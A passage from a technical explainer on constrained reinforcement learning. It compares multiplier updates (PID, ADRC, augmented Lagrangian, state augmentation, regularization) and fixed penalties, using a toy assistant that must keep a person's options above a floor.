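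A proportional term also doesn't stop the switching when the program finds the exact best policy for each multiplier. With K = 1 and an integral step of 0.4, the multiplier cycles through 4.5, 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9, and the assistant still takes one shortcut in every four rounds. The proportional term widens the multiplier's swing from 0.6 to 2.6 without benefiting the person.

### Step sizes and the scale of rewards

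Proportional and derivative terms can make the multiplier jump within a single batch, so the division by 1 + λ mentioned earlier becomes more important. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network's weights:

$$\frac{\nabla J_R + \lambda\,\nabla J_O}{1+\lambda}$$

The result is a weighted average of the two gradients, so it is never longer than the longer one. At λ = 99, the task gets 1% of the weight and the options get 99%, but the policy still takes a step of ordinary size.

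The division also changes the amount of damping that training needs. In the two-action example, it cuts the policy's speed to a third near λ = 2, which raises the threshold for K from 1 to about 1.73. Stooke and colleagues applied the division to both the standard update and their own, so it doesn't explain the differences they found between the two.

The gains still depend on the units of reward. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues multiply the constraint's gradient by

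$$\beta = \frac{\lVert\nabla J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_O\rVert}$$

In the two-action example, raising the share of open actions changes the reward at a rate of 4 and the score at a rate of 2, so β is 2 and the balance point is λ = 1. With rewards of 100 and 60, β becomes 20 and the balance point is still 1. The balance point also gives a designer a sensible starting value for the multiplier.

They tested the correction on a task in which a simple robot moves to a series of goals, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the correction, the three training runs differed greatly, and with the largest rewards the multiplier had still not settled when training ended. The correction made the learning curves nearly identical. An alternative that compared how far each objective would move the policy's action probabilities also worked, but less uniformly.

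Even with the correction, the multiplier's response depends on the units of the option score. Switching from bits to natural units would weaken the response unless the designer raised the gains.

### Results in Safety Gym

The main experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Stooke and colleagues trained robots on four Safety Gym tasks, each with a limit on the total cost of an episode:

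| Robot and task | Cost limit |
|---|---|
| Point robot, moving to goals | 25 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 50 |
| Four-legged robot, walking to goals among many hazards | 50 |
| Four-legged robot, pressing buttons | 200 |

On each task they tried a wide range of integral gains, with the proportional gain at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. They compared settings by adding up the amount by which the cost exceeded its limit at every training update. Updates under the limit counted as zero, so they couldn't offset violations. The totals of 8 bits and 1.5 bits in the earlier two-action example are the same kind of sum, but of shortfalls below a floor.

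Adding the proportional term lowered total violations on all four tasks when the integral gain was below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On the walking task, most oscillations shrank to the level of random noise once the integral gain exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high until the gain reached 0.1. The workable range for that task therefore spanned about three orders of magnitude.

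Stooke and colleagues also plotted final return against total violations for the walking task. Each update rule has a frontier, the best return available at each level of violation. Adding the proportional term extended that frontier to combinations of high return and low violation that the standard update didn't reach at any step size they tried. They attribute this improvement to the steadier multiplier.

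In separate tests, a derivative term removed the initial overshoot on the button-pressing task for the four-legged robot. When the team relaxed a limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car, the derivative term made costs rise gradually towards the new limit. If a designer lowered an option floor during training, a derivative term should similarly make the person's options shrink more slowly, which would leave more time to notice a problem.

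Stooke and colleagues chose their PID gains by hand. In a broader benchmark, Ji and colleagues found that PID training entered the most unsafe range of costs less often than the standard update. But in their final results, the PID method exceeded the cost limit on 11 of 20 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for the standard method. On six tasks that limited a robot's speed, the PID method always stayed within the limit, while the standard method exceeded it on one. Smoother training therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished policy meets its constraint.

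### The augmented Lagrangian in disguise

Combining a multiplier with a quadratic penalty like Platt and Barr's gives the augmented Lagrangian. Writing *s* for the shortfall, μ for the multiplier and *k* for the strength of the penalty,

$$L_k = J_R - \mu s - \frac{k}{2}s^2$$

Stooke and colleagues noticed that their proportional term had a damping effect similar to that of the augmented Lagrangian method. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method can be the same.

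The argument is short when the constraint is an equality, meaning that the score must be exactly *c*. The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is ∇J_R + (μ + ks)∇J_O, so the policy responds to an effective weight of w = μ + ks. If each update adds η times the new shortfall to μ, the effective weight changes by

$$w_t - w_{t-1} = \eta\, s_t + k\,(s_t - s_{t-1})$$

This is a proportional-integral update with an integral gain of η and a proportional gain of *k*. If their starting values match, the two methods produce exactly the same sequence of policies. This holds for any optimizer that uses only gradients.

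An option floor is an inequality, and the equivalence between the two methods is weaker for inequalities. The methods apply the cutoff at zero at different points in the calculation, so their paths can differ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, near a solution where the floor binds and the multiplier is positive, one method converges if and only if the other does. They don't prove that either method will get near such a solution from an arbitrary start.

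Their guarantee that some proportional gain works also requires the solution to be isolated, meaning strictly better than every other nearby setting that meets the constraint. The 75% mix is isolated when the share of open actions is the only variable. A neural network often has many weight settings that produce the same policy, so its best settings need not be isolated.

The equivalence also requires a single policy step per multiplier update. If the program takes several, the proportional-integral method keeps the multiplier fixed after the first, while the augmented Lagrangian recalculates the shortfall at every step. The difference is clearest with exact optimization, where the proportional-integral method switches between extremes forever, as shown earlier. Suppose μ starts at 0.1 and *k* is 4. The augmented Lagrangian is highest at about 51% open actions, which leaves a shortfall of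 0.475 bits. Adding 4 × 0.475 brings μ to 2, and the next optimization gives exactly 75%.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian when the policy takes several steps between multiplier updates. Much of practical reinforcement learning works this way, including the Safety Gym experiments, in which PPO made eight passes over each batch before the next multiplier update. With this method, however, the program must re-estimate the option score after every policy step.

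The proof also helps explain how to set the proportional gain. Oscillation near the solution stops once the gain exceeds a finite threshold, which is √(b/a) in the two-action example. If the gain is far above the threshold, the problem becomes ill-conditioned and some errors shrink much more slowly than others, as at K = 5. The threshold depends on the solution, which the designer doesn't yet know. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest borrowing a method long used for augmented Lagrangians, which raises the penalty when violations aren't shrinking fast enough.

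### Estimating what pushes the score off course

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) tries to estimate and cancel whatever is moving a system away from its target. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied it to the multiplier. Their model treats the multiplier as one force on the constrained quantity and groups everything else, including noise, policy changes and the effect of the task reward, into a single disturbance. The program compares how the quantity moved with how the multiplier alone should have moved it, attributes the difference to the disturbance, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. In the two-action example, the main disturbance is the shortcut's extra 4 points of reward, which a multiplier of 2 offsets.

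The method also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target, which starts at the current value and approaches the limit smoothly. For an option score that starts steady at O₀, the target after *t* updates would be

$$c + (O_0 - c)(1 + \kappa t)\,e^{-\kappa t}$$

where κ sets the speed. If the score starts at 1 bit and κ is 0.1, the target is 1.89 bits after 20 updates and 2.36 after 40. This prevents a sudden jump in the multiplier, but it deliberately tolerates a shortfall early on, which matters if the assistant trains while working with real people.

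The ADRC update can be rewritten as a PID rule that follows the moving target, plus a small term for the target's acceleration. A single number, the speed of the disturbance estimate, links the three gains. The program sets that speed from the costs it observes, which is meant to spare the designer from retuning for each task.

Zhang and colleagues report that ADRC cut the share of episodes that violate the limit by up to 74%, the size of violations by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67%. These best cases compare ADRC with PID, using PPO on a task in which a simulated race car drives to goals, with one ADRC gain lowered to 0.01. The violation rate fell from 79.25% with PID to 20.43% with ADRC. However, a table in the paper's appendix gives the same ADRC figures for a different algorithm on a different task, and lists a violation rate of 23.83% for the race car, which would make the cut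 70%.

At the default gains, the improvements averaged over five runs are smaller but still substantial. The table gives the percentage of PPO training episodes that exceeded the cost limit.

| Task | Standard | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pressing buttons | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Car, circling | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| Race car, driving to goals | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Race car, pushing a box | 58% | 71% | 47% |

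For the race car driving to goals, ADRC's violation rate was 35% lower than PID's. PID did worse than the standard update on two of the four tasks. The gains from ADRC also depended on the learning algorithm. With two algorithms that reuse stored experience, ADRC lowered the race car's violation rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points compared with PID. On a race-car button task with these algorithms, ADRC and PID both did worse than the standard update.

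Some of the improvement comes from staying well inside the limit. ADRC cut violations from 39% to 1% with one algorithm on a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, but the average cost was 12 against a limit of 25, and the average reward fell by a quarter. An assistant trained this way might leave a person more options than the floor requires and do its task less well.

For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, so a program that solves exactly for the best multiplier always gets either zero or the highest value allowed. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the problem so that the multiplier can take values in between, and finds it with a short numerical search. The method kept the average cost within budget in all six settings tested. An intermediate multiplier doesn't by itself determine which mix of actions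 to use, though, since all the mixes in the two-action example tie at λ = 2.

### Noise and the choice of gains

An estimated score fluctuates even when the policy doesn't change, and a derivative term amplifies the fluctuations. In the two-action example, scores from two batches of 100 rounds typically differ by about 0.12 bits by chance. Because the derivative term responds only to falls in the score, these random differences don't cancel out. With K_D = 5, they add about 0.24 to the multiplier on average. The integral term eventually offsets this average increase, but the multiplier still jumps from batch to batch.

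Stooke and colleagues used moving averages to smooth out noise. The average in their proportional term gave 95% of its weight to its previous value and 5% to the newest measurement. Their derivative term used a similar average and compared scores 15 updates apart.

Smoothing, however, adds the kind of delay that the extra terms are supposed to counteract. An average with 95% weight on the past lags by about 19 updates. If the designer of the two-action example applies this average to the proportional term with K = 1, the gain that would otherwise be just enough to stop the oscillation no longer stops it. The share of open actions swings with a period of about 45 updates, and each swing is a little over half the size of the one before. Larger batches reduce the noise without this delay, but require more rounds per update.

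*CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different method for safe reinforcement learning, notes that PID reduces oscillation but requires additional settings. This drawback is worse when there are several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tested a PID method with multiple constraints, using gains similar to those of Stooke and colleagues, and found fairly stable behavior only in a narrow range, such as around an integral gain of 0.001. Every constraint affects the same policy, so a correction for one can disturb the others. A designer who gave each person, or each state, its own floor and multiplier could expect similar trouble.

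ADRC also needs tuning. On a task where a simulated car pushes a box, PPO with ADRC violated the limit in 16% of episodes when one gain was 0.1 and in 86% when it was 1. With the standard update, the rate was 46%.

### When the running sum builds up

A running sum can grow far beyond any useful value while the policy cannot respond. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes the general problem, known as integrator windup, in which a controller reaches its limit, the error persists, and the sum keeps growing.

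Windup can happen in either direction. Suppose an assistant takes the open action for 100 rounds, staying half a bit above the floor each time. An unrestricted sum would fall to −50 bits, and the assistant could then take shortcuts for 33 rounds before the sum got back to zero. The PID rule prevents this by keeping the sum from falling below zero. *SPPID* (2026) instead feeds the multiplier's actual value back into the sum, so the sum drifts back towards zero while the multiplier is at zero.

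The sum can still grow too large even if it is kept from falling below zero. Suppose the assistant needs 100 rounds to discover the open action and leaves the person with 1 bit until then. The sum reaches 150 bits, which gives a multiplier of 60 when K_I is 0.4. Once the assistant finds the open action, the integral part falls by only 0.2 per round, so it takes about 290 rounds to get back to 2. The person has plenty of options during that time, but the assistant loses a point of reward per round.

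Zhang and colleagues (2022) identify this problem when a limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. They replace the running sum with a weighted average of past errors, which cannot exceed the largest of them. On the simulated car task, ordinary PID often broke the cost limit and earned erratic rewards, while the modified version met the limit and performed well. But once the shortfall is zero, the average decays to zero too, which brings back the steady-state error the integral term is meant to remove. The paper's step-by-step algorithm uses a slightly different formula that only lets the average rise. This avoids the decay, but the integral term then cannot come down after a bad start.

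Capping the integral part of the multiplier is a simpler remedy. With a cap of 8, the upper bound found earlier for the optimal multiplier, the integral part returns to 2 in about 30 rounds instead of 290. The cap has to apply to the running sum as well as to the multiplier, or the sum will keep growing and take just as long to fall. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design* uses a standard technique called back-calculation, which feeds the difference between the capped and uncapped values back into the sum.

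A cap also limits the damage when a floor can never be met, because the task keeps some weight in training. But the cap has to be high enough, because with a cap below 2, the assistant would take the shortcut in every round and the person would never have more than 1 bit.

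## Which policy the method delivers

Even after the multiplier has settled at its best value, a designer cannot tell from it which policy to deploy. In the two-action example, every mix scores the same when the multiplier is at its best value of 2, so an assistant that always takes the shortcut scores as well as the 75% mix that meets the floor. A designer can average the policies from training, keep updating the multiplier after training, or change the algorithm so that training ends at the right mix. All three can give the same average option score, but the person's experience differs between them.

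### What the best multiplier leaves open

If the program finds the exact best policy for each multiplier, the final policy depends on when training stops. In the four-round cycle described earlier, a designer who stops at a random moment has a one in four chance of deploying an assistant that takes the shortcut every time. Otherwise the assistant always takes the open action, which is safe for the person but earns 6 points instead of 7.

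Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the zero duality gap to prove that every optimal policy for the constrained problem also maximizes the Lagrangian at the best multiplier. But a policy that misses the floor can reach the same maximum if it earns enough extra reward to offset the penalty. For example, always taking the shortcut earns 10 points and incurs a penalty of 2 × 1.5 = 3.

Such ties occur whenever the best policy has to randomize, because some deterministic policy is always optimal once the multiplier is fixed. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "scalarization fallacy" to treat a CMDP as an ordinary MDP once the multiplier is known.

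If only one policy is best at the right multiplier, as in the earlier dial example, that policy solves the constrained problem and training approaches it. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) studies when a single trained model is good enough in constrained learning more generally. Its bounds on constraint violation depend on how flexible the model is and how curved the objective is.

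### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a program that patrols two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base, R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions. From a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and, within that limit, as much time as possible at the base.

The solution is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin at every step. The program then spends a third of its time in each state. No policy can do better, because the two regions already require two thirds of the time.

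When each region has its own multiplier, the program's reward per step is, up to a constant, 1 point at the base, λ₁ points in R₁ and λ₂ points in R₂.

| Multipliers | Best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the base at every chance | The regions share half the time but need two thirds |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | The program never visits R₂ |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ | The program never visits R₁ |
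| Both exactly 1 | Any policy at all | Depends on the policy |

The optimal multipliers are 1 and 1, but they don't help in choosing a policy because they make every state worth the same. At any other values, the coin-tossing policy is not optimal. The same problem would arise for an assistant that had to give each of two people a third of its time.

A program with memory can solve the problem without random choices by repeating the sequence R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂. It has to remember which region it visited last and how long it has stayed.

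### Averaging the policies from training

One remedy is to save every policy that training produces and have the assistant draw one at random. Many convergence proofs for primal-dual methods apply to this mixture and not to the last policy. In the two-action example, the early shortcuts matter less as the mixture grows, so a mixture of the first 1,000 policies gives the person 2.494 bits on average, compared with 2.44 for the first 100.

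How often the assistant draws a policy matters to the person. If it draws before every round, the person has 1 bit in about a quarter of rounds, at random. If it draws once and keeps that policy, about a quarter of people get an assistant that always takes the shortcut, and they have 1 bit in every round. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures because the guarantee holds only on average over the draw, and a single policy can badly violate the constraint. Drawing at every step isn't always possible. In the earlier example of a door that opens only after two correct actions, the assistant has to keep the same policy for both.

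Storage is the other difficulty, because the designer may have to keep thousands of neural networks. Averaging their weights into one network doesn't solve this, since the resulting network generally doesn't produce the average policy. If there are few states, the designer can instead average the occupancy measures and convert the result into a single policy. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) does this, but its method needs an entry for every state-action pair, which is impractical for a large problem.

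### Keeping the multiplier running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multiplier an input to the policy, alongside the state. Applied to an option floor, their method has four steps:

1. During training, draw many different multipliers at random.
2. Train one network to maximize R + λ(O − c) for whichever multiplier it receives.
3. In deployment, start the multiplier at zero and let the assistant act for a fixed period.
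4. Raise or lower the multiplier according to the shortfall in that period, and repeat for as long as the assistant is in use.

The network's weights don't change in deployment. The multiplier switches the assistant between policies that it has already learned.

If some policy scores above the floor, scores are bounded, and each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's score, then the long-run average option score reaches the floor with probability one. The expected task reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size and B is the largest distance between a single option score and the floor. In the two-action example, B is 1.5, so a step size of 0.4 guarantees an average task reward of at least 6.55 points. The assistant's long-run average is 7.

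The guarantee doesn't cover any particular period. In the monitoring problem, the program left R₁ at once in some periods and stayed there throughout others. Neither policy solves the problem, but the program spent an average of a third of its time in R₁ over all periods.

A person would alternate between having many options and having few. If each period lasts 100 rounds, the two-action assistant takes 100 shortcuts in a row and then 300 open actions. Shorter periods spread the shortcuts out. But in tasks where actions have lasting effects, a short period may give a biased estimate of a policy's long-run score, so the designer can't always use one.

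The multiplier's starting value also affects the early rounds, but not the long-run guarantee. With one-round periods and a step of 0.4, a multiplier that starts at zero gives the person four shortcuts before the first open action, and an average of only 2 bits over the first ten rounds. Starting at 2.5 puts three open actions first and raises that average to 2.6 bits.

The multiplier is a running total of past shortfalls, so it supplies the kind of memory that the patrolling program needed for its fixed sequence. A program that receives the multiplier as an input can also switch its behavior at once, whereas an ordinary primal-dual method that keeps learning in deployment has to relearn the policy. In one run of such a method on the monitoring problem, the program took roughly 8,000 periods to change its behavior after the multiplier crossed 1.

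Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested the method in a larger area, where the program had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. All 100 runs met all four requirements. However, the requirements took up only half the available time, and the program had no other task, so the experiment didn't test how much reward the method gives up to meet them.

With this approach, a designer can change the option floor after deployment without retraining, because the floor affects the choice of policy only through the multiplier. The multiplier must stay within the range used in training. Raising the floor from 2.5 to 2.75 bits would make the two-action assistant take one shortcut in eight rounds instead of one in four. But the assistant has to keep measuring the person's options, and if its estimates are too high, the multiplier stays too low for as long as the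 assistant is in use.

*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026), a paper on software for managing mobile networks, compares this approach with two alternatives. One discards the multiplier after training. The other gives the policy the required threshold as an input but makes no corrections based on measurements. If this second alternative were used to protect a person's options and they fell below the minimum during deployment, the shortfall would persist.

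*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to groups in which each program has its own copy of the multiplier. The copies stay close in value under mild conditions on the connections between programs. This could help the two assistants in the earlier example, which lose reward when they randomize separately. If both switch from shortcuts to open actions at the same multiplier value, they will usually choose the same action.

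### A multiplier for a policy that adapts

The guarantee for multipliers in deployment applies to the long run, but many deployments are short. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) tests a multiplier over deployments of 10 to 50 episodes. The base system, Safe AD, is a network that learns from recordings of a teacher program adapting to new tasks. Its weights stay fixed in deployment, and it adapts by taking its own history as input.

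Their addition, A-Lag, predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, multiplies the action's probability by exp(−λĉ), and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The multiplier λ starts at zero in each deployment and changes after every episode according to how far the episode's cost was above or below the budget. Unlike the network of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, this network has not learned the best policy for each multiplier.

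A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five test environments and a lower final return in four. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, A-Lag went over budget in 18% of episodes, compared with 36% for Safe AD, and its return was 18% lower. But when A-Lag went over budget, it exceeded the budget by about 12 on average, compared with 6 for Safe AD, so the average excess over all episodes was about the same.

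Kwon and colleagues also ran A-Lag with its multiplier held at zero, which isolates the multiplier's effect. In all five environments, updating the multiplier reduced how often episodes went over budget, but for the four-legged robot it raised the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23.

The system is not guaranteed to meet its budget, partly because it predicts only the cost of the next step. Looking only one step ahead would be a serious limitation when protecting a person's options, because a non-refundable booking may leave them unchanged today and remove most of them next week.

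### Making the last policy converge

Regularization breaks the tie between policies by adding a small term to the objective. The usual choice is a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, which is largest when the assistant chooses evenly among its actions. In the two-action example, the best share of open actions then becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2\lambda - 4)/\tau}}$$

Every multiplier now has exactly one best mix. The table shows which multiplier produces the 75% mix, and how much the multiplier must change to raise the assistant's share of open actions from 10% to 90%.

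| Bonus τ | Multiplier for 75% open actions | Multipliers for 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.549 | 0.90 and 3.10 |
| 0.1 | 2.055 | 1.89 and 2.11 |
| 0.01 | 2.005 | 1.989 and 2.011 |

A small bonus requires a very precise multiplier, which slows training, but a large one makes the assistant randomize where it has no reason to. Suppose that in another state two actions leave the person the same options but earn 5 and 4 points. With τ = 1 the assistant picks the worse action 27% of the time, and with τ = 0.1 it almost never does.

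Ding and colleagues combine the entropy bonus with a quadratic penalty on the multiplier, and update the policy and the multiplier simultaneously. They prove that the last policy comes within ε of the best return and within ε of satisfying the constraint after on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error may therefore take 64 times as many updates.

Their other method uses optimistic steps. The program takes a trial step using the previous gradient, measures the gradient there, and uses that new gradient to take the real step from the starting point. This accounts for how the policy and the multiplier will respond to each other. In the two-action example with both speeds at 0.05, optimistic updates make the swings about 27% smaller with each cycle, while ordinary simultaneous updates make them 37% larger, as calculated earlier.

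The optimistic method converges much faster in theory, because its error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every update. But that factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1. The proof also requires that training can start in any state, and that all optimal policies match in how often they visit each state.

In one experiment, a standard primal-dual method oscillated and its last policy violated the constraint. The regularized method's early oscillations died out, and the optimistic method barely oscillated. Both met the constraint, although regularization slightly reduced the reward. PID control was also smooth but earned much less reward. Some of that difference may come from tuning, because every method used the same step size.

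In October 2026, Lu and colleagues improved the guarantee for regularized training. Their algorithm makes one or a few policy updates for each multiplier update. At the end, it fixes the multiplier and trains a new policy for it. This last step needs the entropy bonus, because without it the multiplier would not determine a policy.

With one policy update per multiplier update, the total number of updates is of order 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error ε takes about 11 times as many updates. With two policy updates per multiplier update, halving the error takes about 7 times as many. The proof doesn't require training to start in every state.

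Lu and colleagues compared their method with an unregularized primal-dual method on a problem much like the two-action example. One action earns 1 point and contributes nothing to the constraint, and the other does the reverse. The constraint requires an average of 0.7, so the best policy takes the rewarding action 30% of the time. The unregularized method kept oscillating, while theirs settled at the right mix. Their method also converged fastest among six methods on two small tasks with 21 and 25 states. Training in both tasks started in every state with equal probability, so these experiments didn't test the benefit of dropping the requirement to start in every state.

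Adding a quadratic penalty on the shortfall can also recover the optimal constrained policy. Zhang and colleagues prove this for their method, which gives every state its own multiplier, and also prove that the penalty makes the multipliers converge.

A policy that has converged applies the same rule in every round. In the two-action example, each round has a 25% chance of a shortcut, just as if the assistant drew a saved policy before each round. The outcomes are still random, so some people have bad luck. The table compares the approaches over the first ten rounds, assuming that each has found the right proportions and that the running multiplier uses one-round periods and a step of 0.4.

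| Approach | Average option score over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| One saved policy per person | 1 bit for 25% of people, 3 bits for the rest |
| A new draw every round, or a converged policy | 2.5 bits on average, but 2 or less for about 8% of people |
| Running multiplier, starting at 0 | 2 bits for everyone |
| Running multiplier, starting at 2.5 | 2.6 bits for everyone |

### Training to a slightly higher floor

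A nearly converged policy can still be slightly below the floor, and regularization can cause a further shortfall. If each update shrinks the multiplier λ by a small amount proportional to μλ, training converges only when a shortfall of μλ offsets the shrinkage. In the two-action example with τ = μ = 0.01, the person ends up with 2.48 bits.

The remedy is to train with a floor of c + κ, where κ is a small margin. With a floor of 2.53 bits, the same training settles at 2.51 bits and earns 6.98 points. Ding and colleagues prove that, with a suitable margin, the last policies of both their methods eventually meet the original constraint fully.

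Bai and colleagues bound the average reward lost by raising the floor by a margin κ. Suppose some policy beats the original floor by φ. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policy for the original floor and this policy, in proportions 1 − κ/φ and κ/φ, gives an option score at least κ above the original floor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mixture loses at most κ/φ in average reward. The best policy for the higher floor does at least as well as the mixture, so it also loses at most κ/φ.

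In the two-action example, always taking the open action beats the floor by 0.5 bits. A margin of 0.05 bits therefore requires a mixture with 10% of that policy, which raises the share of open actions from 75% to 77.5% and lowers the reward from 7 to 6.9. The same margin lowers the reward more when the floor is close to the highest achievable score. If the highest-scoring policy beats the floor by only 0.1 bits, a margin of 0.05 bits takes up half of that gap.

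The margin can shrink as the program collects more data. In the algorithm of Bai and colleagues, it is proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples. With this choice, the averaged policy meets the original constraint in expectation, and the algorithm still needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to reach a reward within ε of the best. The expectation is over the randomness in training, so a particular run can still produce a policy that violates the constraint.

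A test of the margin used a simulated queue with room for five customers, where the program chose the service and arrival rates under two constraints. Averaged over 200 runs, both constraint values stayed strictly above their limits with the margin, and the reward was similar with and without it. For an assistant, such a margin would make shortcuts rarer, but the person would still have only 1 bit whenever the assistant took a shortcut.

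## Is a constraint different from a well-tuned fixed penalty?

A designer can also protect a person's options with a fixed penalty, a weight on the option score that stays the same throughout training. This is simpler than a floor with a moving multiplier, and in theory both give the same range of trade-offs between the task and the person's options. In practice, the right weight can be hard to find, it changes when the task's rewards change, and it doesn't produce the right mix when the assistant has to randomize. Unlike a floor, though, a penalty gives the assistant a reason to offer the person more than the minimum.

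### The case for equivalence

A policy that is optimal for a fixed positive weight also solves some constrained problem. Suppose a policy maximizes J_R + wJ_O for some positive weight *w* and leaves the person 2.7 bits on average. No other policy that leaves at least 2.7 bits can earn more task reward, because its weighted sum would then be higher. So the policy is also optimal under a floor of 2.7 bits.

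Conversely, if the duality gap is zero, the best policy for a given floor also maximizes the weighted sum at the optimal multiplier. Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and floors trace the same Pareto front, the set of policies for which neither total can rise without the other falling. But they point out that no simple formula connects a weight to the level it produces, and they consider the floor much easier to specify in many cases.

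At each update, a primal-dual method improves the policy on a reward of the form R + λO, just as a fixed-penalty method does. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a fixed penalty as a multiplier method with a multiplier step size of zero. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study on controlling heating and air conditioning, the multiplier and fixed-penalty versions use the same reward whenever λ is 1.

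### A weight chosen by landing success

Du and colleagues used a fixed weight to train a copilot for *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. As a fast substitute for empowerment, they rewarded the copilot for the spread of the lander's final positions across 10 simulated futures. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose 0.001, which performed best. If the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

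They then used the same weight with 20 human players, who landed successfully in 33% of games, compared with 17% with a copilot trained without the empowerment term. The players also rated their control higher with the empowering copilot, averaging 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of questions.

This is a reasonable way to choose a weight when options are a means to something else. The team wanted more successful landings and had no required level of empowerment, so a floor would just have given them a different number to tune. But you can't tell from a weight of 0.001 how many options the pilot had. The weight is also measured in points per unit of spread in the lander's position, so there is no reason to expect it to suit another task or another measure of options.

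### A problem that no weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong choice for a requirement that is not negotiable. One of their arguments uses a problem with a single variable, *x*, between 0 and π/2:

$$\min_x\; \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \varepsilon$$

As *x* increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest *x* that the limit allows. If ε is 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

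With a fixed weight *w*, the program instead minimizes cos x + *w* sin x. The graph of this function bulges upwards, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. The function equals 1 at x = 0 and *w* at x = π/2. If *w* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If *w* is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. If *w* is exactly 1, the two ends tie, so no weight leads to π/6.

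Setting the weight to the correct Lagrange multiplier doesn't help. For ε = 0.5 the multiplier is about 0.58, and with that weight the weighted sum is highest at π/6, so a program minimizing the sum would move away from that point.

A moving multiplier can solve the problem, but only with damping. When Ramirez and colleagues used proportional-integral updates with a large proportional gain, the program found the right *x* at every limit they tested. With the standard update, *x* either oscillated or got stuck at one end. So the example supports damped multipliers over fixed weights.

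### Whether the failure carries over to options

Allowing the program to randomize closes the cosine problem's duality gap of 0.37. If it chooses 0 half the time and π/2 the other half, sin x averages 0.5, which meets the limit on average. Cos x also averages 0.5, which is better than the 0.87 it gets without randomizing.

An assistant in a CMDP can normally randomize, and with a fixed option score its trade-off curve is concave, as shown earlier. The cosine failure can therefore occur only if the designer restricts the assistant to deterministic policies, the neural network can't represent the right policy, or the option score depends on the assistant's own policy.

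Even with a concave curve, a fixed weight may not be enough. In the two-action example, the best policy jumps from one extreme to the other at a weight of 2, where every mix ties. A designer who tries many weights will see scores of 1 bit and 3 bits but not 2.5.

Csaba Szepesvári's essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difficulty. A player breaks even with any strategy, including always playing rock, against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, but always playing rock loses to an opponent who adapts. A fixed weight is like the opponent who never adapts, so at a weight of 2 the assistant loses nothing by always taking the shortcut, whereas a multiplier would rise in response.

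Szepesvári's essay is more broadly about the reward hypothesis, Rich Sutton's proposal that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward. He concludes that this is too limiting for problems with constraints, because adding up the rewards with fixed weights is not enough to solve them. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* similarly shows that a fixed reward cannot express every goal in a broad class that includes constrained problems. A moving multiplier gets around this limitation by changing the reward during training.

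Szepesvári's remedy still uses ordinary single-reward algorithms, but updates the multipliers faster than the policy. Most convergence proofs assume the opposite. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy slowly settled at the right mix when the multiplier was updated faster than the policy, and kept swinging between the extremes when it was updated more slowly. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the approach works in general.

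How much a fixed weight loses by not randomizing depends on the problem. The essay cites a result from Altman's book that if some policy meets the constraints of a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, then there is an optimal policy that randomizes in no more states than there are constraints. With one option floor, that policy randomizes in at most one state.

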